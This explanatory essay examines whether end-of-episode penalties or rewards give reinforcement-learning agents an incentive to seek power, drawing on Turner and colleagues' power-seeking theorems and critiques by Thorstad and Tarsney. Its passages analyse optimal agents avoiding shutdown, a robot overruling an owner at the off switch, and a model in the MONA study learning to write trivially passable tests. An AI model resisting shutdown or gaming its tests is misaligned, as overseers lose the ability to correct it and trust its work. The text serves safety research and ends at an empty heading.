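# Terminal penalties, terminal rewards and the incentive to accumulate power

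## End-of-episode scores and what it means to seek power

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act, scoring what happens, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This training often happens in short runs called episodes. A designer who worries about how the agent leaves its environment at the end of an episode can add a *terminal term*, a part of the score that depends only on the environment's final state. The term is a terminal reward if it gives points for chosen final states or features of them, and a terminal penalty if it subtracts points for specified damage and is otherwise zero.

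Theoretical work on power-seeking suggests that the choice between terminal penalties and terminal rewards matters. In many environments, most ways of assigning values to end states favour agents that keep many end states within reach, which is close to what researchers mean by having power. An agent that can only lose points, and only for a few listed kinds of damage, looks like an exception, but it may not be one.

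### A robot, a vase and twenty steps

Suppose a household robot has the task of carrying cups from the living room to the kitchen. The *state* of its environment is everything about the flat that affects what can happen next, including where the robot is, how much charge it has, where the cups are, and whether the vase in the hallway is whole. At each time step the robot takes an *action* (move, lift, put down, wait) and the state changes, sometimes partly by chance. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Each delivered cup earns half a point, and these points are the *task reward*. The episode stops after twenty steps, whatever the robot is doing, and the state at that moment is the *end state*.

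A survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses the name "finite horizon problem" for a task like this one, where the length of the episode is fixed and known. The quantity that training tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, each multiplied by a power of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. From the first step of the robot's episode that is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{19} r_{20}.$$

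Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, and it makes the agent favour early points over later ones. At γ = 0.9, a point on the twentieth step counts for about 0.135 of a point on the first, so a designer who discounts heavily has to make an end-of-episode term correspondingly large. A twenty-step sum is finite without discounting, so γ can be 1, as it is for the robot from here on.

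### Why anyone would score the end state

Suppose the robot can deliver five cups in its twenty steps by going through the hallway, where it knocks over the vase, or four cups by taking a longer route that leaves the vase intact. The task reward is 2.5 points for the hallway and 2 for the longer route, so training pushes the robot to use the hallway. The owner wants to put flowers in the vase tomorrow, but the reward is summed only over the twenty steps.

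In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) trace the whole problem of side effects to the possibility that people will have further tasks for the agent in the same environment. Nobody resets the environment between tasks, so each task starts from whatever state the last one left.

The fault shows up in much simpler settings than a flat. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an environment with only two states. In state A, the agent can stay put for no reward or jump to state B for one point. State B has no exit, and the agent loses a point for every further step there. With a fixed number of steps, the best policy is to wait in A until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before the agent loses any points. They also trained a simulated hopping robot that received the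 remaining time as an input. It learned to throw itself forward as time ran out. This "photo finish" gained distance but would have ended in a fall if the simulation had continued.

Any score that covers only a window of time likewise leaves out what happens afterward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. Adding up the rewards within each clip ranks the car that is about to crash higher, because only the scrape has brought a penalty so far.

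Some designers avoid long episodes on purpose, because an agent that collects points over a long future has a use for anything that will help it collect later, including control over its surroundings and over the source of its points. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) proposes an agent called BoMAI that has no use for outside power. It shares a closed room with a human operator and picks actions only for the current episode's reward. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same agent, explains that the episode's rewards are already settled before any outside power could help the agent. The agent has to learn this, so the result holds only in the limit, as its model of the world becomes accurate.

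*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shortens the horizon further, to a single step in its basic version, and tests the idea on language models. In one environment, the model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training across both steps taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, but training that optimised each step separately did not. An agent trained this way gets no reward for later results, so any foresight it needs must come from a separate reward. In MONA, that reward is an overseer's estimate of how useful each action will prove.

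Like the approval in MONA, a terminal term is foresight that someone adds by hand, but it depends on what actually happens after the action, which MONA's approval must not. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state in its episode and that a MONA agent does not. An agent that trains over a whole episode with a terminal term is an ordinary agent in this sense, so from its first step it has an incentive to control the end state.

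*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists short-sighted training among the designs that might prevent harm even when overseers fail to notice bad behaviour, but it also warns of lost performance. Such training may also not work as intended, because an agent trained on short episodes can still reason beyond the current episode, even if it places no value on what comes later. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that adds 1 point now and subtracts 10 points in the next episode. An agent that counts only the current episode's points will press it, unless it expects the agent in the previous episode to have reasoned just as it does. In that case, it expects to have inherited a loss of 10 if it presses and nothing if it refrains, so refraining looks better by 9 points.

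Even if the horizon does hold, the score must still account for the vase. For tasks that continue past the time limit, Pardo and colleagues credit the agent at the cut-off with the estimated value of the last state, which is all the task reward it could expect from there on. This works well. After training in episodes of only 200 steps, the simulated hopper kept going for at least a million steps. But the credit is itself a terminal term, and it makes rewards from the whole long future count again, along with any reasons they create for gathering resources. A designer who chose short episodes for safety wants a narrower term that protects the vase and preferably does nothing else. The obvious candidate is a terminal penalty with a *damage list*, the set of end states or features of end states for which the agent loses points. The robot's list contains only the broken vase.

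### Power over the environment and power over people

Terminal terms are a concern because even a narrow one might give the agent a reason to gather power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which they make precise by averaging over many reward functions. Money gives power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and a person in physical restraints has little power. An action seeks power, relative to some alternative, when it leads to states in which the agent has more of it. This definition does not depend on motive, so even a robot with a mundane task seeks power when it docks at its charger, because a full battery is useful for nearly everything.

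For the robot, the relevant measure is roughly the number of end states it can still reach after a given choice. Those end states make up its *option set*. With a full battery and both doors open it can reach many, but with a flat battery in a closed cupboard it can reach only one. Breaking the vase also shrinks the option set, because a whole vase can end the episode whole or broken, while a broken one can only stay broken. Turner and colleagues note that, in a room with a vase, their results suggest optimal policies tend to avoid breaking it straight away, so in this case the incentive to keep power matches the owner's wishes.

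Power over the environment differs from power over people, which is the ability to get one's way regardless of what they want. A robot gains some power over its owner by locking them out of the room with the off switch. An agent alone in its environment can have plenty of the first kind of power and none of the second. Turner and colleagues prove their theorems about power over the environment. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies disempower other agents. The two kinds of power are most clearly connected in the case of the off switch, because an owner who uses it ends the robot's options, so the robot can keep them open only by overruling the owner.

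### What a minus sign changes

In the robot's flat, where every episode lasts twenty steps and ends in exactly one scored state, the sign of the terminal term makes no difference, even though an agent that can never gain from the term sounds more modest than one that can. Let $p(s)$ be the probability that a policy ends the episode in state $s$, $F(s)$ the terminal term, and $R$ the policy's average task reward. The policy's expected return is then $R + \sum_s p(s)F(s)$. Adding a constant $c$ to the score of every end state raises this return by $c$ for every policy, because the probabilities sum to 1, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

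1. Before the change, the policy's expected total is $R + \sum_s p(s)F(s)$.
2. After it, the total is $R + \sum_s p(s)\,(F(s)+c) = R + \sum_s p(s)F(s) + c\sum_s p(s)$.
3. The probabilities sum to 1, so every policy gains exactly $c$ and their ranking stays as it was.

Discounting would turn $c$ into $\gamma^{19}c$, which is still the same for every policy. Knox and colleagues make a similar argument about a constant added at every step. When all trajectories from a state have the same length, the constant shifts every total by the same amount, but the argument fails when the agent can change the length of its episode.

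With $c = 1$, a penalty that scores an intact vase 0 and a broken one −1 becomes a reward that scores them 1 and 0. The robot's two routes have these totals:

| Route | Task reward only | Whole 0, broken −1 | Whole 1, broken 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the hallway, vase broken | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Long way round, vase whole | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Adding either the terminal penalty or the terminal reward reverses the robot's choice, making the long way better by half a point. The two also give the same difference between the routes when the vase only might break. If the hallway broke the vase only three times in ten, its average total would be 2.2 under the penalty and 3.2 under the reward, which is 0.2 more than the long way in both cases.

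A difference between the scores of end states can change the agent's choice. Reward shaping illustrates this. The designer assigns each state a number, its potential, and gives the agent small bonuses for moving to states with higher potential, hoping to speed up learning without altering which policy is best. Over an episode, the bonuses cancel except for a fixed starting amount and a leftover that depends on the potential of the end state. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies that leftover as the part that can alter the optimal policy. In a fixed-length episode, if every end state had the same potential, the leftover would be constant and would not affect which policy is best.

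So if "penalty-only" is to mark a real difference between agents, it has to mean something other than having negative scores. There are two candidate meanings.

A terminal penalty can leave many end states tied for best. If a robot can finish in any of three rooms, with a vase whole or broken, there are six possible end states. The penalty scores the three with a whole vase 0 and the other three −1, so the terminal penalty alone gives the robot no reason to prefer one room over another. A terminal reward with six different values would make one end state the best, and the robot would have a reason to keep that state within reach. This difference comes from the tie, which would remain if the designer scored the whole-vase states 1 and the others 0.

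The other candidate is that the agent earns nothing for improving on a *baseline*, the outcome with which its end state is compared. Suppose the owner's cat will knock the vase over at step 12 unless the robot moves it. Under the plain penalty, a robot that rescues the vase scores 0 instead of −1, and avoiding that loss is worth as much to it as gaining a point. This gives the robot what Krakovna and colleagues call an interference incentive, a reason to depart from the default course of action that comes only from the added term. A designer could instead use as the baseline what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Subtracting the baseline's score does not remove the incentive by itself, because the robot's choices do not affect the baseline and the subtraction is again a constant. The designer also has to cap the term at zero, so that it is negative when the robot does worse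 than the baseline and zero when the robot does better, as it would by rescuing the vase.

A term can have either property without the other. For example, the plain vase penalty has ties but no baseline. A score that falls by a different amount for each possible shortfall from a baseline has the cap but fewer ties.

The question is then whether a terminal penalty removes the robot's incentive to seek power or redirects it. If the penalty removes the incentive, the robot has no more reason to conserve charge, hold on to keys and keep doors open than it already has because of the cups. If the penalty redirects it, the robot still gathers control, but over whatever might break the vase.

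## When every end state can have any value

The claim that end-of-episode scores create an incentive to seek power rests on a counting argument. The argument is simplest when any end state can have any value and the agent has no other source of points. Any effect a terminal penalty has on the incentive comes from making some part of this argument fail.

### Three endings for Pac-Man

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a moment from the video game Pac-Man. A ghost is close by on Pac-Man's left. If he goes left, the ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he can finish at a cherry or at an apple. Turner and Tadepalli ignore the game's usual score and give these three end states the values 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. An agent that wants the highest value heads for whichever end state is worth 10.

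| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best end state | First move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Right |

Four of the six assignments favour survival, although none of them places any value on survival itself. Most favour it because the maze has two end states on the right and only one on the left.

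The same result follows without listing the cases. In any assignment that makes death the best end state, swapping death's value with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Each assignment where death is best therefore yields two where survival is best, and the swaps never produce the same assignment twice. This works for any three different numbers. If Pac-Man could reach a thousand end states by going right, and all the values were different, death would be best in only one of every 1,001 reassignments.

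In this example, "seeking power" means turning right, which keeps two endings within reach for a little longer but gives Pac-Man no control over anyone. He then picks one ending and has no options left.

### Putting a number on power

Counting end states is a rough measure. The formal one comes from Turner and colleagues, whose theorems the Pac-Man example illustrates:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

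Here $s$ is the agent's current state, $R$ is a reward function that gives each state a number, and $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over such functions. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted return the agent could get from $s$ under $R$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal D$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that reward. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

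Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1.

1. In a shutdown state with no exit, the agent collects the same reward $r$ at every step, so its value is $r/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting $r$ leaves $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$, and the fraction in front turns this back into $r$. The average of $r$ is 1/2, so the power of the shutdown state is 1/2.
2. In a state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there, it gets the better of two rewards at every later step. The chance that both are below $x$ is $x^2$, so the better one has density $2x$ and average $\int_0^1 2x^2\,dx = 2/3$.
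3. With $n$ such states to choose from, the same calculation gives $n/(n+1)$.

The second option adds 1/6 to the agent's power, the third adds 1/12, and the hundred-and-first adds about one ten-thousandth. An option adds less power if the agent cannot stay in it. If the agent can visit the second state but has to step back out each time, its power is about 7/12 when γ is close to 1, because it collects that state's reward only on every other step.

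Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, computed these averages for agents in small grid mazes. For a short-sighted agent, power was highest at junctions and lowest in dead ends. For a far-sighted agent, it was concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze, which were not far from any other cell.

The formula assumes perfect play, so it can give odd results. Some policy would have a person choose the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that person has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant that uses the best policy the agent actually knows. They describe an environment with five end states, two of which are each reached by a single action in an astronomically long list. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it has found three of the end states, and would be 5/6 if it knew all five.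 By this measure, an agent gains power by learning how its environment works.

### What "most" means

Average power depends heavily on which reward functions are averaged. If $\mathcal D$ contains only the function that gives one point for being shut down and nothing for anything else, the shutdown state has the most power. To avoid choosing a distribution, Turner and colleagues make their claims about orbits. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all functions produced by reassigning its values among the states. The six rows of the Pac-Man table are one orbit.

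A claim such as "going right is better than going left" holds for *most* reward functions, in their sense, if in every orbit it is strictly true for at least as many members as its opposite is. Ties count for neither side. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because an orbit that is evenly split or consists entirely of ties still meets the condition.

The theorems about where agents end up concern the average reward per step over an unlimited future. This average depends only on the pattern the agent settles into, not on rewards it earns on the way. Turner and colleagues describe such a pattern by the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. For an agent that reaches one state and stays there forever, the share is 1 for that state and 0 for the rest.

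Their Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run patterns, a larger set $D$ and a smaller set $D'$, both available from the same starting state. It has two conditions:

- $D$ must contain a copy of $D'$, which means that swapping certain states in pairs turns every pattern in $D'$ into a pattern in $D$.
- The patterns in $D$ and $D'$ must have no states in common with any other pattern that could be uniquely best for some reward function.

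Under these conditions, for most reward functions, $D$ contains an optimal pattern if either set does. Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent could stay for good. If the agent can reach at least two such states, then for any given one of them, ending up elsewhere is at least as good as ending up there for most reward functions. With a third such state, the advantage is strict in at least some orbits.

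The corollary allows the agent to pass through the state in question, as when a robot idles in the centre of a room and then moves on. But an agent cannot leave a shutdown state, so entering it means ending up there. An agent that does best to end up elsewhere must therefore avoid being shut down at all. Turner and colleagues conclude that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions in many environments where shutdown is possible.

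Optimal agents do not necessarily seek power, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. With uniform random rewards and γ at its limit of 1, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions. Power and optimality go together more reliably when the agent faces a choice it cannot reverse and one branch contains a copy of the other. Examples would be choosing whether to lock a door and throw away the key, or whether to break a vase.

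### From the long run to the last step

The household robot's episode lasts twenty steps, whereas these theorems concern an endless future. The two cases are connected because an agent that stays forever in a state worth 10 has an average reward of 10, so ranking the states it could stay in by average reward is the same as ranking them by their value as end states. Turner and Tadepalli treat the two as one problem.

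In an episode of fixed length, the states that matter are those the agent can occupy at the last step, even if it can't stay in them. If a 20-step episode ends while a robot is rolling through a doorway, the doorway is its end state. End states more than 20 steps away don't count. With those changes, the swapping argument still holds. Turner and Tadepalli apply it to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game, with a score that depends only on what is on the screen at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible for a player who has left the first room than for one who has stayed, so most assignments of values to screens favour leaving.

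The task reward vanishes in a long-run average, but in a twenty-step total it can outweigh the terminal term. Suppose the robot has to choose between a cupboard with one possible end state and a hallway with ten others, and going to the hallway means delivering one cup fewer, which lowers the task reward by half a point. Without that loss, and with all the end states' values drawn independently from the same range, the hallway would be better in ten cases out of eleven, or 91%. With the loss and values between 0 and 1, it is better in only about 41%. If the values run from 0 to 10 instead, this rises to 86%. The larger the terminal term is relative to the task reward, the more the robot behaves like the agent in the theorems.

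### Agents that are not optimal, and agents that minimise

Optimal agents are rare outside small examples, so Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker property they call *retargetability*. A decision procedure takes a setting, such as the values of the end states, and produces a choice. Call the smaller set of outcomes $A$ (here, death) and the larger one $B$ (the cherry and the apple). The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if some reassignment turns every setting that makes $A$ the likelier choice into one that makes $B$ likelier. In that case, at least as many settings in each orbit favour $B$ as favour $A$.

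Their Theorem 3.6 quantifies the tendency. It requires $n$ reassignments that each turn a setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$. The results must all be settings the procedure accepts, and no two of them can coincide. Every setting that favours $A$ then has $n$ of its own that favour $B$, so each orbit contains at least $n$ times as many settings that favour $B$ as favour $A$. For Pac-Man, $n$ is 2. The earlier paper left open whether a larger imbalance in options produces a stronger tendency, and the theorem shows that it does. If one direction leads to 500 copies of what the other offers, it is favoured at least 500 times as often.

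Some procedures lack the property. For example, changing the values cannot redirect a procedure that always walks into the ghost. The result also depends on whether the values attach to moves or to where the player ends up. Suppose a player of Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If the designer assigns five different values to the moves, climbing down is best in only one reassignment in five, so most settings lead to death. If the designer assigns the values to where the player ends up, most settings lead down the ladder.

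In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to every rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, where utility is the value that the rule works from. The larger set must contain $n$ copies of the smaller one, and the swaps that produce the copies must leave the whole menu of options unchanged. The appendix runs four such rules through the six Pac-Man assignments:

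| Rule | Survival likelier | Death likelier | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest value | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick the lowest value | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick at random, strongly favouring higher values | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick at random among values of at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The second row describes an agent that minimises utility. It dies only when death has the lowest value, which happens in two of the six assignments. Minimising a set of values is the same as maximising their negatives, and reassigning the negatives produces the same kind of orbit, so reversing the agent's aim doesn't change the count.

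The count also applies to an agent that can only lose points, because that agent still maximises its score. Subtracting 10 from every entry in the Pac-Man table leaves no end state with a positive value. But as in the robot's vase example, subtracting a constant doesn't change how the end states rank, so survival is still the better choice under four of the six assignments.

The last row of the table is a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any outcome that is good enough. A caption in the appendix gives the share of assignments that strictly favour survival as two-thirds for all four rules, but the entries for the satisficer give one-third. Whenever death is worth 10 or 5, death and one of the fruits both pass the threshold, so the agent is as likely to die as to live. The theorem still holds, because no assignment makes death more likely than survival. But the tendency to favour survival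 is weaker because the satisficer treats different outcomes as equally good, as a terminal penalty does when it gives most end states a score of zero.

### Designers do not draw values at random

These results count every reassignment once, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely to be specified than others. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this a central objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines that he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and that he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. A version of him with the values reversed would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list, with still lower values, gives 24 possible reassignments, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. Nobody would infer that he is three times as likely to be a criminal as a helper, because his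 values came from his upbringing and were unaffected by the number of crimes he could commit.

Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to write good reward functions, but reply that it may still be hard to find the members of an orbit that do not reward harmful power-seeking. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends treating outcomes equally for a different reason, which is that it expresses ignorance about what an agent ultimately wants. He says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI agents will be anything close to random.

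Thorstad's objection seems right for a terminal term, because its designer knows what it contains. A designer who has written "lose a point if the vase is broken" learns little about the robot by considering what would happen if that point were attached to some other state. The count is more useful as a warning about terms that somebody writes without thinking about which options they favour. It is also relevant to agents that learn something other than what the designer wrote, though whether trained networks behave like optimal policies is a separate, empirical question.

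Thorstad's second objection concerns what counts as one end state. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is true, and designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much the same and value them alike. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, including in the original shutdown case.

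The same thing happens in the Pac-Man example if death is relabelled as three end states, one for each of three ghosts, and the game is otherwise unchanged. Five different values can then be assigned to the five end states in 120 ways, and the best end state is a death in 72 of them.

This problem has a partial answer for a terminal term, because the term determines which differences between end states matter. If it depends only on the vase's condition, every end state with a whole vase has the same value, however many such states a description of the flat distinguishes. Reassigning values among individual states can break this by giving two whole-vase states different values. A count consistent with the term has to reassign values among the features the term depends on, and there may be very few of those.

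### From open options to powerless people

Thorstad argues that the theorems do not support Turner and colleagues' conjecture about agents gathering resources at others' expense. The theorems suggest that an agent with some unspecified aim would resist being switched off. This resistance would help explain why people could not stop an agent that was already trying to take control of humanity, but it gives no reason to think that an agent would try. An agent whose goal is to benefit humanity or save the whales can also want to be in the best position to achieve it.

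Disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Thorstad reports this argument from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who also notes that a bias towards keeping options open is weaker than a bias towards making them as secure as possible.

Tarsney agrees that power need not be a contest. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested. Each friend has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But he thinks it plausible that power becomes at least partly a contest once agents want different things and will not give way.

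Some experimental evidence supports this. When Harris put two agents with unrelated goals in the same grid, they tended to compete over the positions that were useful for many goals. In one case, an agent could have benefited from being able to trap the other in a dead-end corridor by standing at its entrance, but this would have meant giving up some of its own options, which it valued more. These results come from small grids and average over many reward functions, so the problem of equal counting applies to them too. They do show that two agents can come into conflict even when neither has a goal that concerns the other.

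A further gap lies between what would be useful to an agent and what the agent will do. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of power-seeking often run together:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the claim about permanent disempowerment, and he finds that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish it.

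In the formal model, the step from something being useful to an agent pursuing it is smaller than the bank example suggests. An optimal agent's values already include everything it cares about, so an objection to robbery appears as a low value for outcomes in which it has robbed someone. The disagreement is then again about which values agents are likely to have. The model does not include the further step to catastrophe. Pac-Man's three end states don't involve people, and there is no threshold at which having more options becomes control over humanity.

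### What an agent would pay for power

Gallow complains, in a passage that Tarsney quotes, that power is trivially worth having if it is defined as being able to get what one wants at no cost. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent whose basic desires are chosen at random, and finds that they still bias it towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the desires it has. On Tarsney's reading, Gallow accepts that some goals are useful to nearly every agent but does not count power among them.

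Tarsney tries to get a less trivial result by comparing whole positions. He describes a position by its available *lotteries*, the probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, rules nothing out, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

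If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, this agent is more likely to choose the larger set, but not certain to, because it may have no use for the extra lotteries. If the larger set extends the available lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Real choices are seldom like this, because gaining one thing usually means giving up another. Tarsney therefore also considers positions that offer larger sets of different outcomes, as the cherry and the apple do in comparison with death. His result here is weaker. If a position contains a relabelled copy of another's lotteries, plus one more, the agent is at least as likely to choose it, but the extra lottery may not raise the probability if it appeals only to agents that would have chosen that position anyway.

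He answers the charge of triviality by arguing that agents will accept some risk to gain power. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.5 where it is and could move to a position worth 0.9, but the attempt might fail and leave it with 0. The attempt is worth making as long as the chance of failure is below 4/9. The same reasoning counts against power-seeking when the agent's present prospects are good. An agent that already expects 0.85 should accept a risk of no more than about 6%.

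Tarsney thinks predictions based on power alone work best for agents with a real chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost at will. Hardly any agent could do better than that, whatever it wanted. He expects the argument to be much less predictive in a world with many powerful parties, where grabbing power is risky and closes off pleasant alternatives such as a quiet life.

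He also proves that no ranking of positions by power can be complete and still predict what a random agent will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position the agent can rule out any single outcome and then gets one of the other nine at random. In another it can make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. Which position is the more powerful depends on what the agent wants:

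| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Triple the odds of one |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it is satisfied with nearly every outcome. Such an agent mainly wants the power to prevent the few outcomes it dislikes, so it prefers positions in which it can rule an outcome out. An agent that is hard to please wants the power to bring about the few outcomes it likes. A robot that loses a point for a broken vase, and otherwise doesn't care how its episode ends, is about as easy to please as an agent can be.

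## When only listed damage is penalised

How easily such an agent can avoid a penalty depends on how many end states its damage list covers. Suppose an agent has ten possible end states. Going left leads to one of them, and going right leads to a choice among the other nine. The designer attaches a penalty of 1 to k of the ten, and the rest score 0. The agent has no task reward, and nothing happens by chance.

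The count below is an illustration and does not come from the literature. It follows Turner and colleagues in giving equal weight to every reassignment of the values, which here means every choice of k end states to penalise.

### Counting the placements

1. Right is strictly better when the left end state carries a penalty and at least one end state on the right does not. The left end state carries a penalty in k/10 of the placements. That leaves only k − 1 penalties for the nine states on the right, so at least one of them is free for any k from 1 to 9. Right is therefore strictly better in k/10 of the placements.
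2. Left is strictly better when its end state is free and all nine on the right carry a penalty. This requires k = 9, and it happens in 1/10 of the placements.
3. In every other placement the agent can score 0 in either direction, so the two directions tie.

| Penalised end states | Placements | Right better | Left better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 45 | 9 | 0 | 36 |
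| 5 | 252 | 126 | 0 | 126 |
| 8 | 45 | 36 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| None, but ten different values | 3,628,800 | 3,265,920 | 362,880 | 0 |

Going right is better nine times in ten when the ten end states all have different values. If only one end state is penalised, going right is better in just one of the ten possible placements of the penalty, and in the other nine the direction makes no difference to the score.

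Nine penalties give the same proportions as ten different values. Adding 1 to every score changes no choice in an episode of fixed length, but it makes the nine penalised states score 0 and the remaining one score 1. The agent therefore has a single goal, which is why right does so well with nine penalties. A "penalty-only" agent can be anywhere between having a short list of damage to avoid and having a single goal, depending on how many end states are penalised.

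A list's wording doesn't reliably show how many end states it penalises. In the flat with three rooms and one vase, "the vase is broken" covers three of the six end states. "Anything has moved" is just as short, but it could cover every end state except one, which would leave the robot with a single goal.

The theorems' claim that most reassignments favour the larger option set still holds for a short list, because right wins one placement and left wins none. Turner and Tadepalli's stronger version, that right should win at least nine times as often as left, also holds, since one is more than nine times zero. But neither version covers the nine ties.

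A short list also limits how many options are worth having. If one end state carries a penalty and the agent doesn't yet know which, two end states within reach are enough to guarantee a score of 0. The agent therefore has a reason to keep one alternative open, but gains nothing from a third end state. In general, with k penalties, k + 1 end states are enough. If nine of ten end states carry penalties, each further end state within reach adds a tenth to the chance of including the one good one.

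A designer can check whether being switched off is one of the penalised end states, but needs to be careful, because an entry can penalise shutdown without mentioning it. If the list includes "the robot is away from its dock", a robot that its owner switches off in the hallway loses a point, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off.

### What settles a tie

An indifferent agent still needs a way to choose. Under one of the decision rules that Turner and Tadepalli analyse, it picks at random among the best outcomes. If the one penalised end state is on the right, the other nine tie for best. Eight of those are on the right, so the agent goes right with probability 8/9. Averaged over all ten placements of the penalty, it goes right 90% of the time, the same as when the ten end states have different values. If it instead tosses a coin whenever left and right tie, it goes right 55% of the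 time. If it goes left whenever they tie, because left takes less effort, it goes right 10% of the time.

So the tie-breaking rule can restore nearly all of the tendency that the short list removed. Nobody explicitly chooses that rule for a trained agent. Turner and Tadepalli expect that when the end-of-episode reward in Montezuma's Revenge favours no result over another, the learning algorithm's built-in biases decide, and that these would keep the player in the first room. If they are right, ties are fairly safe for that kind of agent. Ties would be less safe for an agent that already tended to explore or gather things before the penalty was added.

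Small rewards can also settle a tie. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines reward functions that give some credit for a stepping stone as well as for the goal it leads to. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then spend a long time elsewhere. If the stepping stone earns even a little, an agent that maximises its average reward stays there and never goes on to the goal. That example depends on an endless future and particular numbers, whereas under a short damage list any positive reward is enough to decide a tie. A designer who adds a hundredth of a point for finishing with a full battery has given the robot a reason to charge whenever its options are otherwise tied.

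Usually, though, the agent has a task, and the task determines whether it has an incentive to accumulate power. Suppose a spare battery would raise the household robot's chance of delivering one more cup by 40 percentage points. A cup is worth half a point, so the battery is worth 0.2 points. Fetching the battery takes the robot past the vase, which raises the risk of breaking it by one percentage point.

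| Penalty for a broken vase | Gain in task reward | Expected penalty | Net value of fetching the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal term | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |

A robot with no terminal term fetches the battery. A robot with a penalty of 10 also fetches it, although the battery is worth only half as much to that robot. The choice changes at a penalty of 20, and at 100 the robot leaves the battery alone.

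Only the risk to the vase deters the robot. If the battery were in a room with nothing breakable, fetching it would be worth 0.2 however large the penalty. A terminal penalty therefore leaves the task's incentive to gather resources in place, except where gathering them endangers something on the list. Where resources would make listed damage less likely, as they might if a cat or a visitor could break the vase, the penalty strengthens the incentive to gather them.

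### How large a penalty can be

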